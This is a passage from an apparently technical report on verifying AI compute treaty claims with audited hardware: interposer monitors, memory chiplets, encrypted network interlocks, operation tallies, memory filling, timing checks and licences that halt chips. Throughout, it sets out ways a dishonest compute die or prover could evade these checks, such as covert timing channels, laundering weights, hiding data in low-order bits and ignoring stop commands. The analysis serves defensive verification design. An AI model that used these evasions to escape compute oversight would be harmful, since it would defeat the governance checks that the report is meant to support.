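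For a treaty, the rules would cover outside links as well as memory addresses. Listing every permitted partner would take a lot of circuitry. The basic design has 16 address rules per monitor, and the team found that most of the circuit layout's overheads roughly doubled each time the number of rules doubled. A list of 16,000 partners would be a thousand times as long. The monitor would need less circuitry if it allowed traffic only to other audited devices, and encryption keys determined which of those devices could communicate.

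The team simulated the circuits and laid them out with commercial design tools, but did not manufacture them. The monitors lengthened the slowest signal path by 1.13% and increased power use by 12.95% compared with the same system without security features. The monitors didn't make the interposer larger, because the dies on top determine its size.

These figures come from a system much slower than an AI accelerator. Its slowest signal path takes about 10 nanoseconds, which allows roughly 100 million clock cycles per second. At that speed, a connection that moves 4 bytes per cycle would carry 0.4 gigabytes per second, about 1/7,500 of the H100's memory traffic. A monitor running at 500 megahertz would have to handle 6,000 bytes of that traffic in every cycle, or more than 90 addresses if each request covered 64 bytes. If the memory stays inside the protected package, claim 4 requires covering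 only NVLink and PCIe, which would take about a third of that capacity.

### Checking the messages that keep memory consistent

Processors that share memory exchange cache coherence messages to keep their local copies of the same data consistent. Williams and colleagues describe a trojan that overwrites another die's memory using only permitted coherence messages, so a monitor that checks only ordinary reads and writes would miss it.

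The same paper describes two kinds of checker for this traffic, both inside the interposer. One sits where messages enter from the dies, looks up whether the sender may use the address, and stops the system if not. The other sits beside the memory controllers. In some systems, the memory broadcasts each request to every die, so a hostile die can learn what the others are doing by listening. This checker replaces the broadcast with a targeted reply that hides the request from dies without permission.

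The entry checkers slowed programs by about 4% on average. The test system had 64 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design, and ran single-core programs from SPEC 2006, a collection of general-purpose benchmarks. Programs that rarely needed data from outside their core's local memory slowed very little, while those with heavy message traffic slowed more. When several programs shared the system, it sometimes ran faster because the second kind of checker removed unnecessary broadcasts. An AI accelerator moves data to and from memory almost continuously, so 4% is a poor guide to the slowdown there, which nobody appears to have measured.

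Williams and colleagues also report that a secured active interposer used 3.2% less total power than an unsecured passive one. This doesn't contradict the 12.95% increase in the 2020 test, where both versions had an active interposer. The later comparison also includes the savings from moving voltage regulators and communication circuits into the interposer.

### Can the parties audit an interposer?

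Factories can make interposers on the same old processes as a security die, which helps an audit. But interposers are large, because they extend under the compute die and all the memory stacks. In the later design, logic filled only 2.68% of the interposer, but inspectors would still have to confirm the rest was empty. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the logic to a small area, so that the maker only has to produce a small chip like the silicon bridges Intel uses to join neighbouring dies. Under a treaty, that chip could be the security die, provided all the outside links ran through it.

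Some of the other protections don't transfer to a treaty. Williams and colleagues recommend hiding the interposer's wiring from the factories that make the other dies, so that a saboteur can't tell where a trojan would do the most damage, but the parties to a treaty would have to show each other that wiring. Nabeel and colleagues, who had in mind government agencies that build secure computers from commercial parts, assume that the owner is honest, assembles the package in a trusted place and doesn't attack it physically. Under a treaty, the owner is the prover, so both parties would have to supervise the assembly and approve any change to the rules.

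### A monitor under the memory

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, written for a 2025 workshop, Petrie proposes putting the audited silicon beneath the HBM stacks. An open-source guarantee chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and sign statements about it. It could take snapshots of memory, record the accelerator's instructions, or check random samples of the declared computations and data transfers. Petrie claims this would work without relying on the integrity of other components, including the main accelerator die.

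Several leading accelerators use HBM, which follows a common standard, so one chiplet design placed between the memory and the wiring below it could serve different makers. That position would also make the chiplet hard to remove or bypass without damaging the package.

HBM stacks already have logic at the bottom. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with 12 memory dies on top of a logic base die. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?*, a base die typically includes a controller and a simple test engine from the memory maker. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that HBM had little or no programmable computing ability, although Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add it.

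Custom base dies could offer a place to put an audited block between the compute die and memory. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* reported in August 2025 that they would arrive with HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, and named OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD in connection with them. A custom base die might take over the memory controller from the compute die, which would leave less of the memory system inside closed silicon. But a base die designed by the maker of the compute die would be no more trustworthy than the compute die. The parties would need an audited block in the base die and proof that all the traffic goes through it. No memory maker appears to have announced such a product.

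Speed is another difficulty. Cox (2026) reports in *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* that the chip designer Rambus offers a controller for a later version, HBM4E, that moves 4.1 terabytes per second per stack. Eight stacks would carry over 32 terabytes per second, more than ten times the H100's total. A monitor running at 500 megahertz under each stack would have to handle 8,200 bytes per cycle. A newer manufacturing process would make this easier, but the parties would lose the audit advantages of an old one.

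### Does it really not rely on the compute die?

Petrie's claim holds for the contents of the memory, because the compute die can't forge a snapshot if the monitor reads the stack itself. A monitor in the memory's path would also remove the main obstacle to checking matrix products, which was the time it takes to move the data to the security die. It would receive the matrices whenever the compute die read them from memory or wrote them back.

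The accelerator may spread each matrix over several stacks, so no monitor would have all of it. Freivalds' method still works. Each monitor can multiply the entries it receives by the matching random numbers and send the partial sums to one of the others, which adds them up. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, each monitor sends at most 10,000 numbers instead of its share of the matrix's 100 million entries.

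The claim is weaker for the workload as a whole, because the compute die decides what to write to memory. All compute dies have some fast memory of their own. Groq's LPU, an AI chip, uses only on-chip memory (Future of Memory and Storage conference slides, 2025), so a monitor under the HBM would have nothing to observe. d-Matrix (2025), which makes chips for running trained models, describes a product with 2 gigabytes of on-chip memory that moves 150 terabytes per second, alongside 256 gigabytes of external memory at 400 gigabytes per second. Two gigabytes is enough for a model with a billion 2-byte weights. A prover could load a small undeclared model once and run it with very little further traffic to external memory.

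A memory monitor alone can't establish claim 4 either. The compute die can send results from its on-chip memory straight to NVLink, without writing them to HBM first. Recording the instructions stored in HBM wouldn't show whether the die runs them. Petrie's chiplet would provide strong evidence about one of the compute die's connections, but other audited parts would have to cover the rest.

### An interlock at the network card

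Petrie and Aarne's interlock comes closest to what claim 4 requires. In its ideal form, it is the only way for data and instructions to enter the accelerator. It could be a chiplet in the package, but Petrie and Aarne again favour the network card, because outside companies might replace or reprogram the card without the accelerator maker's help. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines.

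The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need to know little about the compute die. But unlike a passive meter, it has to match the speed of every new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would therefore give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and control of the encryption circuits, and leave the rest of the high-speed design to others. Large cloud companies could probably replace their own network hardware and protocols, but at considerable cost.

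Recording the traffic shows how much data left, but the data could still go to the wrong place. A network address is only a label, and the prover controls the cables and switches. Petrie and Aarne deal with this by encrypting the data so that only approved devices can read it. They call the procedure encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives the unique ID of each.
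2. Each guarantee processor works out from the declaration which partners it will send data to.
3. It obtains the partners' public keys. It can request them from an outside governance body, which may approve the connection and set limits on speed or duration, or look them up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with each partner's public key and sends it to them.
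6. Each partner decrypts the session key with its own private key, and may check that the sender has approval.
7. The partner loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

If the prover splices an undeclared accelerator into a cable, that accelerator receives only encrypted data. The compute die can't give it the session key, which never leaves the audited parts. The compute die also can't hide a message in the encrypted data, because it can't predict how encryption will change what it sends. Data sent by the undeclared accelerator would fail the authenticity check at the receiving end.

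The public keys need as much protection as the session keys. If the prover could add a false entry to the table, it could register its own device as audited. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors the manufacture of the security hardware publish its own table, so anyone can compare them. Step 3 is also politically sensitive because a body that approves connections would know the layout of every cluster and could block a state's legitimate work. Some states would probably prefer the local table for that reason.

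The procedure uses one session key per sender, which is efficient because AI chips often send the same data to many partners. But anyone who breaks into a single device can read everything its partners send to it, and can pose as those partners. Occasional signatures with each sender's private key would make posing harder. Some network switches speed up training by adding up the numbers that pass through them. They can't do this with encrypted data, so they would need audited hardware and keys too. Ordinary switches can forward the data without decrypting it.

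### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a standard method that both scrambles data and detects changes to it. They assume about 50 operations per byte for the scrambling and about half as many again for detecting changes, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the share of its computing power is

bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

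The last column of the table shows how many dedicated circuits a security die would need instead if each circuit encrypted 16 bytes per cycle at 500 megahertz.

| Traffic | Speed | Operations per second | Share of an H100 | Dedicated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% | 375 |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% | 113 |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% | 16 |

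The PCIe line in Petrie and Aarne's paper repeats the HBM speed by mistake, and the June 2025 version still has the error. Their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.

Memory traffic takes by far the most computation to encrypt, and it is growing. At 32 terabytes per second, encrypting it would take 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than an H100 can perform. Claim 4 doesn't require this encryption as long as the memory stays inside the protected package. Encrypting both NVLink and PCIe would take about 4% of an H100's computing power, or about 130 dedicated circuits.

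AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits. The circuit can prepare these bits before the data arrives, so the encryption itself adds almost no delay. But the circuit must never use the same starting number twice with the same key, because a single repetition could let an attacker work out secret information and forge messages. A restart could cause a repetition by resetting the counter that supplies these numbers, so the guarantee processor should create a new session key every time it starts.

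Petrie and Aarne also describe a cheaper variant that doesn't scramble the data. The sender attaches a real authenticity code to only some blocks of data and a fake code to the others, and the receiver checks a random selection of the real ones. If the receiver checks one block in a thousand, a prover who alters 1,000 blocks has about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who alters 5,000 has less than 1%. Because the data isn't scrambled, anyone on the network can read it, including an undeclared accelerator. The variant can therefore expose false data coming in but can't stop real data from going out, which claim 4 also requires.

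### The connections an interlock leaves open

An interlock at the network card doesn't cover NVLink, so a prover could connect undeclared accelerators to a rack's NVLink switches. That connection would be much faster than the network. As of April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its Blackwell accelerators might be able to encrypt NVLink, but had published no details. Even if they can, the encryption circuits and keys would be inside the closed compute die.

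The parties could instead put the whole rack in a tamper-evident enclosure and audit everything that crosses its boundary. The rack would count as one declared device with 72 accelerators, and the interlocks would sit on its 72 network cards and its few other outside connections. This could be ready much sooner than a new package. But the prover would have to defeat only one enclosure to reach 72 accelerators, and technicians would have to open the enclosure whenever something inside needed repair, though spare accelerators could reduce the number of repairs.

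Some traffic has to enter and leave the cluster even when nobody is cheating. Training data comes in from storage, saved copies of the model go out, and users send questions and receive answers. A prover could disguise an exchange with another cluster as any of these. Petrie and Aarne discuss this problem in the context of counting a training run's operations, and their remedies also suit claim 4. The interlock could allow small amounts of unexplained data, keep a running total, and require an auditor's confirmation for anything larger. It could also delay data from outside by a few seconds. This might be enough to slow two clusters training one model together, because their accelerators have to exchange results constantly.

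A strict cap could leave a text service undisrupted. A token, the short piece of text that a language model handles as one unit, takes about 4 bytes, so a limit of 10 megabytes per second would allow 2.5 million tokens per second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for the 405-billion-weight model would take more than 22 hours, or about 14 minutes if the prover compressed the updates a hundredfold. The prover could also exchange updates less often, so the parties would need to set the cap with a wide margin. Images, video and large training datasets would need more capacity than text, and the parties would have to negotiate exceptions for them.

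### What the monitors can't observe

Even complete coverage doesn't reveal what happens inside the compute die. Nabeel and colleagues exclude activity within a die from their guarantees. If the compute die trains a small secret model in its own memory, an interlock may record nothing unusual.

The interlock can also record data that it can't interpret. If the compute die encrypted its results before handing them over, the interlock would receive bytes that look random. The parties could forbid this and compare samples with the declared job, but the comparison would have to allow for rounding differences, so the compute die could still hide some information in the last digits of its numbers. Using 2 of the 16 bits in each number would hide 10 gigabytes in an 80-gigabyte memory. Hidden data between declared chips doesn't violate claim 4, which concerns only the identity of the partners, but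 it matters for claims about the kind and amount of work.

Finally, the compute die can signal even if it cannot choose what data it sends. It could vary the timing or size of its messages, or its power use, and an accomplice outside could measure the variations. Williams and colleagues warn that a hostile die can use delays in shared wiring as a hidden channel, and Nabeel and colleagues suggest adding power sensors to a future interposer. These channels are slow. A die that signalled one bit per millisecond would send about 11 megabytes a day, which is enough for a secret key or a short report but not for joint training. The interlock could narrow the timing channel by sending packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, though this would waste some capacity.

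Claim 4 therefore holds against a dishonest compute die if audited silicon covers every link that leaves the package or enclosure, the encryption keys stay out of the compute die, and the parties limit traffic with the outside world. To cover the network alone, the parties would have to replace the network cards, and encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power. Today's racks fail the first condition because their NVLink connections don't pass through audited silicon. The parties would have to enclose each rack and audit its boundary, or persuade accelerator makers to redesign the package so that NVLink runs through an audited die.

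## Can the security die show that no undeclared work was done?

Even if audited silicon covers every outside link and all the prover's declared jobs pass their checks, the prover could still have left a job off its list. Checking more samples wouldn't reveal the missing job, because every check starts from something the prover declared.

In Baker and colleagues' framework, a verifier has to establish that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and within the rules, and separately that no undeclared uses exist, whether on known clusters or hidden ones. A cheater will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the whole scheme is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. A prover could also break the rules a little in each place, so Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each part, for example to half the overall limit.

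To find an omission, the verifier needs a total that doesn't come from the list. A bank discovers an unrecorded withdrawal by counting the cash. With AI chips, the verifier could try to total the operations the chips were able to perform, or the memory they had available. Claim 5, that training compute stayed under a limit, needs only a ceiling on the total. Claim 6, that nothing undeclared ran, is harder because the verifier has to account for the whole total.

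### What could the chips have done at most?

A chip can't exceed its peak speed. If N chips can each perform R operations per second, they can perform at most N × R × T operations in T seconds. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), this gives

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵.

If a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations, the verifier can tell that these chips haven't broken the cap in 90 days without any counters or logs from inside the package. But the most work the chips could have done grows with time, and it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 116 days. From then on, the verifier would have to know whether all that work went into one model.

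A cap of 10²⁵ is much harder to verify, because the chips could reach it in less than 12 days. The prover could offer to put 8,750 of the 10,000 chips in sealed storage, and the remaining 1,250 could then do at most 9.7 × 10²⁴. If the prover wants to keep all 10,000 running, the capacity bound is not enough, and the verifier would also need evidence that they ran below 13% of their capacity for the whole period.

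Even the easy case depends on the elapsed time, the number of chips and their peak speed. The verifier can measure the time independently. The chip count comes from the treaty's registry, the security dies' heartbeats and inspectors' counts of stored chips. The peak speed normally comes from the maker, and in this example the verifier can no longer rule out a breach of the 10²⁶ cap if the true speed is 29% higher than the data sheet's figure. The parties also have to define an operation. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in 90 days.

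A speed test gives only a lower limit on the chip's peak speed, because a dishonest compute die can run slowly whenever it recognises a test. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier needs an upper limit. It would get one by comparing the chip with known chips or scanning the silicon, as it would to check any suspect data sheet.

Scanning a die to bound its speed tolerates more error than scanning it for a hidden function. Two swapped cells can disable a security check, but if inspectors overlook 1% of the arithmetic circuits, the bound is wrong by only about 1%. The clock speed is harder to determine because a scan doesn't show how fast the maker can run the circuits. The parties could add a margin to allow for this. If the verifier assumes that every chip runs at twice its data-sheet speed, it can still certify the 10²⁶ cap for about 6,400 chips over 90 days, or for 10,000 chips over 58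 days.

### A tally that travels with the data

The capacity bound covers everything the chips did, but a cap on training compute applies to each model separately. A prover with 10,000 chips might use them to train a hundred small models, all well under 10²⁵, or one large model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who reports that 80% of a data centre is serving users and 20% is training, when all of it is working on a single training run. A developer could also describe consecutive stages of one run as several unrelated runs.

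Their solution is a tally that follows the data from chip to chip. It relies on the interlock and works as follows:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for its accelerator and sets that session's operation count to zero.
3. The interlock adds its accelerator's operations to this count as they happen.
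4. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and that session's count.
5. The receiving interlock copies any new sessions into its own log. If it already lists a session, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The log needs a separate entry for every session because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a running total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000.

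A chip may still be calculating while it sends a long result, so the log at the start of the transmission could be out of date by the end. The interlock can add an allowance to its own count before it starts sending, and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds the allowance. It would also hold back incoming data until the transfer ends. Because receivers keep the highest count for each session instead of adding the counts together, the error from these allowances doesn't build up.

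Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sessions takes about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because accelerators typically exchange gigabytes. The relative overhead is larger for small messages. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a 280-kilobyte log, which would add about 3% to a 10-megabyte message. If that is too much, intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips.

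### Work that enters from outside

A prover could defeat the tally by training a model almost to the limit, saving the weights, and loading them as if they were ordinary training data into a fresh cluster, where the log would start at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. To prevent it, the interlock hashes all data that arrives from outside and adds the hash and the amount of data to the log. An auditor who has inspected the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where it came from, can later confirm the hash.

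The parties could also impose a long delay without inspecting anything. The interlock would accept outside data only with proof that its hash existed some months earlier, for example in a public blockchain. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that a prover would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. The delay would be very inconvenient for an honest developer wanting to train on last week's data, so most new data would probably have to go through an auditor.

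Developers also have legitimate reasons to build on an earlier model. The exported weights can then carry a signed certificate with the full log, and the new run inherits the old entries. If two models share part of their history, the session IDs show the overlap, so it isn't counted twice.

The tally misses some work because it records only sessions whose data reached the final result. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating synthetic training data. If 1,000 chips each generate such data and 900 of them produce nothing worth sending, those 900 don't appear in the log. The parties would have to decide whether the limit covers such work, and if it does, they would need the capacity bound for the whole cluster.

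### Half of the tally survives a dishonest compute die

The interlocks supply the session IDs. The compute die can't remove a log entry or add a false one, because audited silicon writes the log and protects it in transit. If the interlocks cover every link, the log is a reliable record of which chips could have contributed to a model. A compute die with hidden non-volatile memory could carry data from one session to the next, but it would gain little unless that memory could hold a large model's weights.

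Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can accurately count its own accelerator's operations. They suggest taking the count from performance counters, from the code sent to the chip, or from estimates based on its power use. The first two sources are only as reliable as the compute die. If the die reported only a third of its operations, a false figure would enter the log, and the interlocks would pass it unchanged to every other chip in the cluster.

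The interlock can avoid the problem by logging an upper limit on the chip's work instead of a figure from the compute die. It has its own clock, so it can calculate this limit by multiplying the chip's peak speed by the time since the session began. This is the same capacity bound as before, but applied only to the chips that contributed to one model instead of the whole fleet. If a model's log lists 1,250 chips that each worked for 90 days, the total can't exceed 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the verifier can confirm that the model stayed under a cap of 10²⁵. The other 8,750 chips can stay in use, as long as their sessions don't appear in that log.

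Logging work as if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed overstates what honest provers did. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly achieve around 50% of that speed, so a developer who performed 5 × 10²⁴ operations would have about 10²⁵ on its log. The parties could raise the limit to compensate, but a prover with unusually efficient software could then do more computation than others under the same limit.

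With those figures, claim 5 holds only as an upper limit on the work done. It requires an independent estimate of peak speed, interlocks on every link, and an auditor or a long delay for outside data. The limit is about twice the true figure for typical training, and nothing the compute die reports can safely be used to lower it. It also covers only registered chips. Training on a secret cluster leaves no log, and a security die in a declared data centre cannot detect it. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, which would be difficult for chips already sold.

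### Filling the memory

Claim 6 concerns the chips in the declared data centre. One way to test it is to leave no free memory for undeclared work. A chip needs memory to hold a model, so the security die could fill any memory that the declared job doesn't use.

The security die would generate random-looking filler from a short secret key and have the compute die write it to memory. At unpredictable moments, the security die would request the contents of randomly chosen addresses and set a deadline for the reply. It doesn't need to store the filler, since it can recreate any part from the key. The compute die doesn't have the key and can't compress the filler, so it can return the right data reliably only if it keeps all of it. If it has overwritten 5% of the filler, 100 random requests will detect this with a probability of more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

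The compute die could store the filler elsewhere and fetch it for each check. Fetching from another machine takes longer than reading local memory, so a tight deadline for responses would help catch this, and an interlock would record the data leaving. The die could also move the filler out, run a secret job and bring the filler back before the next check. PCIe's full speed is 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so moving 80 gigabytes out and back takes about 2.5 seconds. The security die would have to check about every two seconds to make this not worthwhile.

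An idle chip is the easiest case, because filler can take up all of its memory. A busy chip needs most of its memory for the declared job, and the contents of that memory change constantly. The security die can compare parts of the memory with the prover's declaration, as it does when it samples declared arithmetic, but much of the memory holds intermediate results that last only a fraction of a second.

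All this assumes that the verifier knows how much memory there is. If the maker declares 80 gigabytes and the package contains 96, a secret job could use the other 16. Inspectors could probably catch this, because the HBM stacks come from separate companies and follow a common standard. They would have more trouble with memory inside the compute die, because they can learn its size only from the die's maker or from scans. A few undeclared gigabytes there would be enough for a small model, and testing the HBM would not reveal them.

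### Timing the chip

A related method uses up the chip's arithmetic capacity instead of its memory. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) shows how a verifier can check, without using any secret key in the chip, that an Nvidia A100, one generation older than the H100, is running the right program. The verifier in SAGE is a protected program on the host computer's processor. In an AI package, the security die could take that role.

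1. The verifier loads a checking program onto the accelerator and sends it random numbers.
2. The checking program reads its own code in an order that depends on those numbers, and combines what it reads into a checksum.
3. The verifier calculates the same checksum separately and measures how long the accelerator took.
4. If the checksum is correct and on time, the two sides set up a shared secret key. The checking program then hashes the code of the real job, so that the verifier can compare it with the approved version, and launches it.

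An attacker who alters the checking program must add instructions to hide the change. The program keeps all of the chip's processor blocks and registers busy, so any added instruction slows it down. In the team's test, the unaltered program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds. With one added instruction that did nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. A chip running the unaltered program would miss the deadline about once in 200 runs, and the verifier would then repeat the test.

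That result came from a simplified version of the program, without a defence against an attacker who runs an altered copy while calculating the checksum from the original. Adding the defence reduced the program's use of the chip to 75% of its peak, which leaves spare capacity that an attacker could use for hidden work. The team found a way to restore full use, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes, depending on its processor, to calculate the expected checksum, which they considered too slow to be practical. Even the simplified version, which ran for half a second on the accelerator, took a server processor at least 21.6 seconds to check. A small security die would be far slower and would probably have to calculate its questions and answers in advance.

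A bigger problem for a treaty is that Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the accelerator's exact configuration, including the number of cores and the clock speed, and that the accelerator's hardware is trustworthy. Their attacker controls the software on the machine. If the hardware is actually twice as fast as declared, it can finish the checksum in half the time, spend the other half on secret work and reply just before the deadline.

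The checking program also has to be the fastest one possible, or an attacker can write a quicker version and use the time saved for undeclared work. The team reported that their hand-tuned code was about 230% faster than the same code from Nvidia's standard tools, and they had to work out much of the instruction format because Nvidia publishes little about it. The maker of the compute die already knows those details, so a prover with the maker's help might find a faster program than the verifier's experts can.

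Finally, the guarantee covers only the launch of one job. Another program could take over once the job finishes, so the verifier has to repeat the test before the next job. While a job is running, the system tries to keep other programs out by occupying the resources the job doesn't need, but it relies on the accelerator's hardware to stop them from using those resources.

Timing is therefore most useful when the verifier trusts the compute die's maker but worries that the prover has changed the software. It adds little if the die comes from the prover's own industry.

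### Adding up the declared work

In the last approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the verifier adds up the declared work that has passed its checks and subtracts it from the capacity bound, the most work the chips could have done. If too little capacity remains for a violation, the prover has shown that it didn't commit one.

Chips never reach their theoretical peak. Suppose the prover declares that the 10,000 chips did a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At peak speed they could have performed 7.8 × 10²⁵, so more than half the capacity is unexplained even if the prover declared everything. The verifier therefore has to estimate what a good team could have achieved. If its experts think that 40% to 60% of peak is realistic, the chips could have performed between 3.1 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That leaves between 0.1 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained, so the verifier can't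 exclude a secret run of 10²⁵.

Assuming an efficiency at the high end of the range gives a cheater less room but leaves honest provers with capacity they can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help provers reach the assumed efficiency, possibly in return for payment, since better efficiency would lower the provers' power bills. Another option is to forbid provers from exceeding the assumed efficiency, but a dishonest compute die could do so without reporting it.

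Repeated work makes the estimate worse. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart point out that a run reported as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A prover could claim to have done this extra work and use the time for something else. Rerunning a sample of the job wouldn't show whether the original chips repeated the work, because the results are the same either way. Chips that serve a finished model normally don't repeat work this way, so they are easier to account for.

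A prover with several kinds of chip can also hide spare capacity by misreporting which chip did which job. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. In a given time, the first can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of each job and says that each server spent all its time on the job it is worse at. In fact, each server did the job it is better at, finished in half the time and was free to do undeclared work in the other half. The verifier can respond by accepting only assignments that are close to the most efficient.

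Data centres also run work that isn't AI, such as weather simulation, and methods for checking neural networks may not apply to it. The parties could either require the prover to run this work on ordinary processors or agree on a separate check for each type of work.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the size of the fleet. The table shows what share of a fleet's 90-day capacity a prover would have to hide to run 10²⁵ operations in secret.

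| Registered chips | Capacity over 90 days | Share needed for a secret run of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Impossible |
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 13% |
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.13% |

Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. On 100,000 chips, that variation is as large as the share of computing a cheater would need. They conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared work. That tolerance will probably have to shrink, because fleets are growing and developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability.

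Power measurement is an independent check on all these estimates. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that a monitor calibrated only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded time windows of prohibited training. However, the monitor can miss hidden training if the operator was already training during calibration.

Claim 6 fails as worded because a dishonest compute die can always do some undeclared work, and neither memory filling nor timing can rule it out without figures from the die's maker. The verifier can support a weaker claim, that undeclared work on the registered chips stayed below a stated amount. For 1,000 chips, the capacity bound alone puts that amount below 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To show that 100,000 chips stayed below 10²⁵, the verifier would have to account for nearly 99% of their capacity, and nobody appears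 to have shown that this is possible even with honest hardware.

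## Will a dishonest compute die obey a limit or an order to stop?

Claim 7, that the chip stops without a valid licence, is about the chip's future behaviour. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this licensing a pause button, because a treaty body could halt large AI projects by refusing renewals, even after the chips had reached their owners.

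The security die can, on its own, check the signature on a licence and use its clock to tell when the licence runs out. It then has to make the compute die stop, either by ordering it to or by withholding something it can't work without.

### One expiry, two designs

Suppose a licence runs out at midnight and the verifier refuses to renew it. If the security die relies on an order, the following could happen:

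1. At midnight, the security die sends the compute die a stop command.
2. The compute die replies that it has stopped, and continues training.
3. The security die signs a log entry with the command and the reply.

If the compute die falsely reports that it has stopped, the verifier has a valid record of a shutdown that never happened. A power meter might reveal that the die is still running, but it would not stop the training.

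If an interlock carries all the package's outside traffic, it can withhold data instead:

1. At midnight, the interlock erases its session keys and stops passing data.
2. The compute die finishes whatever it can do with the data in its own memory.
3. It needs results from other accelerators for the next training step, and none arrive.
4. If the verifier later grants a licence, the interlocks create new keys, and the operator restarts the job from its last saved copy.

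The compute die's cooperation doesn't matter here because it never held the keys. But the interlock has to cover every link, including NVLink, as it does for claim 4. If the parties enclose a whole rack and put interlocks only at its boundary, its 72 accelerators can keep working together without a licence. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would need about 4.4 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, and they couldn't send the result out.

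Strictly speaking, the compute die in a single package doesn't stop either. An 80-gigabyte memory holds a model with 40 billion 2-byte weights, and the die could keep running it, but no questions could reach the model and no answers could leave. An audited part in the path to the HBM could cut off that memory too, leaving only the die's on-chip memory. This part would be simpler than a memory monitor because it would only have to block traffic, not interpret it.

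Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes using a chip's own firmware to disable it. Existing chips could support this design within a year if they accept only signed firmware, block rollback to older versions and have secure non-volatile memory. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. Because these features are inside the compute die, the design gives no assurance if that die is dishonest. It suits export controls, where the seller's country trusts the chip and worries about the buyer.

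### What should a licence measure?

A licence for a number of operations, like any operation count, relies on a figure from the compute die, which a dishonest die could falsify. O'Gara and colleagues also mention licensing a number of memory transfers, which an audited part in the memory path could count itself. Licensing by time is simpler still. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles, but warn that with a cycle counter an operator could leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later.

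The length of the licence determines how much work a state can do after it decides to break the treaty. If 10,000 chips have just received three-month licences, they can perform almost 8 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences run out. With weekly licences, they could perform at most 6 × 10²⁴. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need daily licences to stay below 10²⁵, and a million chips could reach it in under three hours.

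Short licences burden honest operators, particularly in data centres kept off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering the licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The operator could then receive licences without risking a data leak along the same path.

### Why a secret needed only once is weak

Withholding works only if the compute die keeps needing what the security die controls. The table compares several options for a package with a dishonest compute die.

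| What the audited part controls | When the compute die needs it | How the prover could get around the control |
|---|---|---|
| A stop command | Never | Ignore the command |
| The key to encrypted firmware | At each start | Copy the decrypted firmware once and load it on every chip |
| Electric power | Constantly | Connect another supply, if the switch is within reach |
| Session keys for outside links | Whenever it exchanges data | Break into the audited part of each package |
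| Access to HBM | Almost constantly | Break into each package, or use only on-chip memory |

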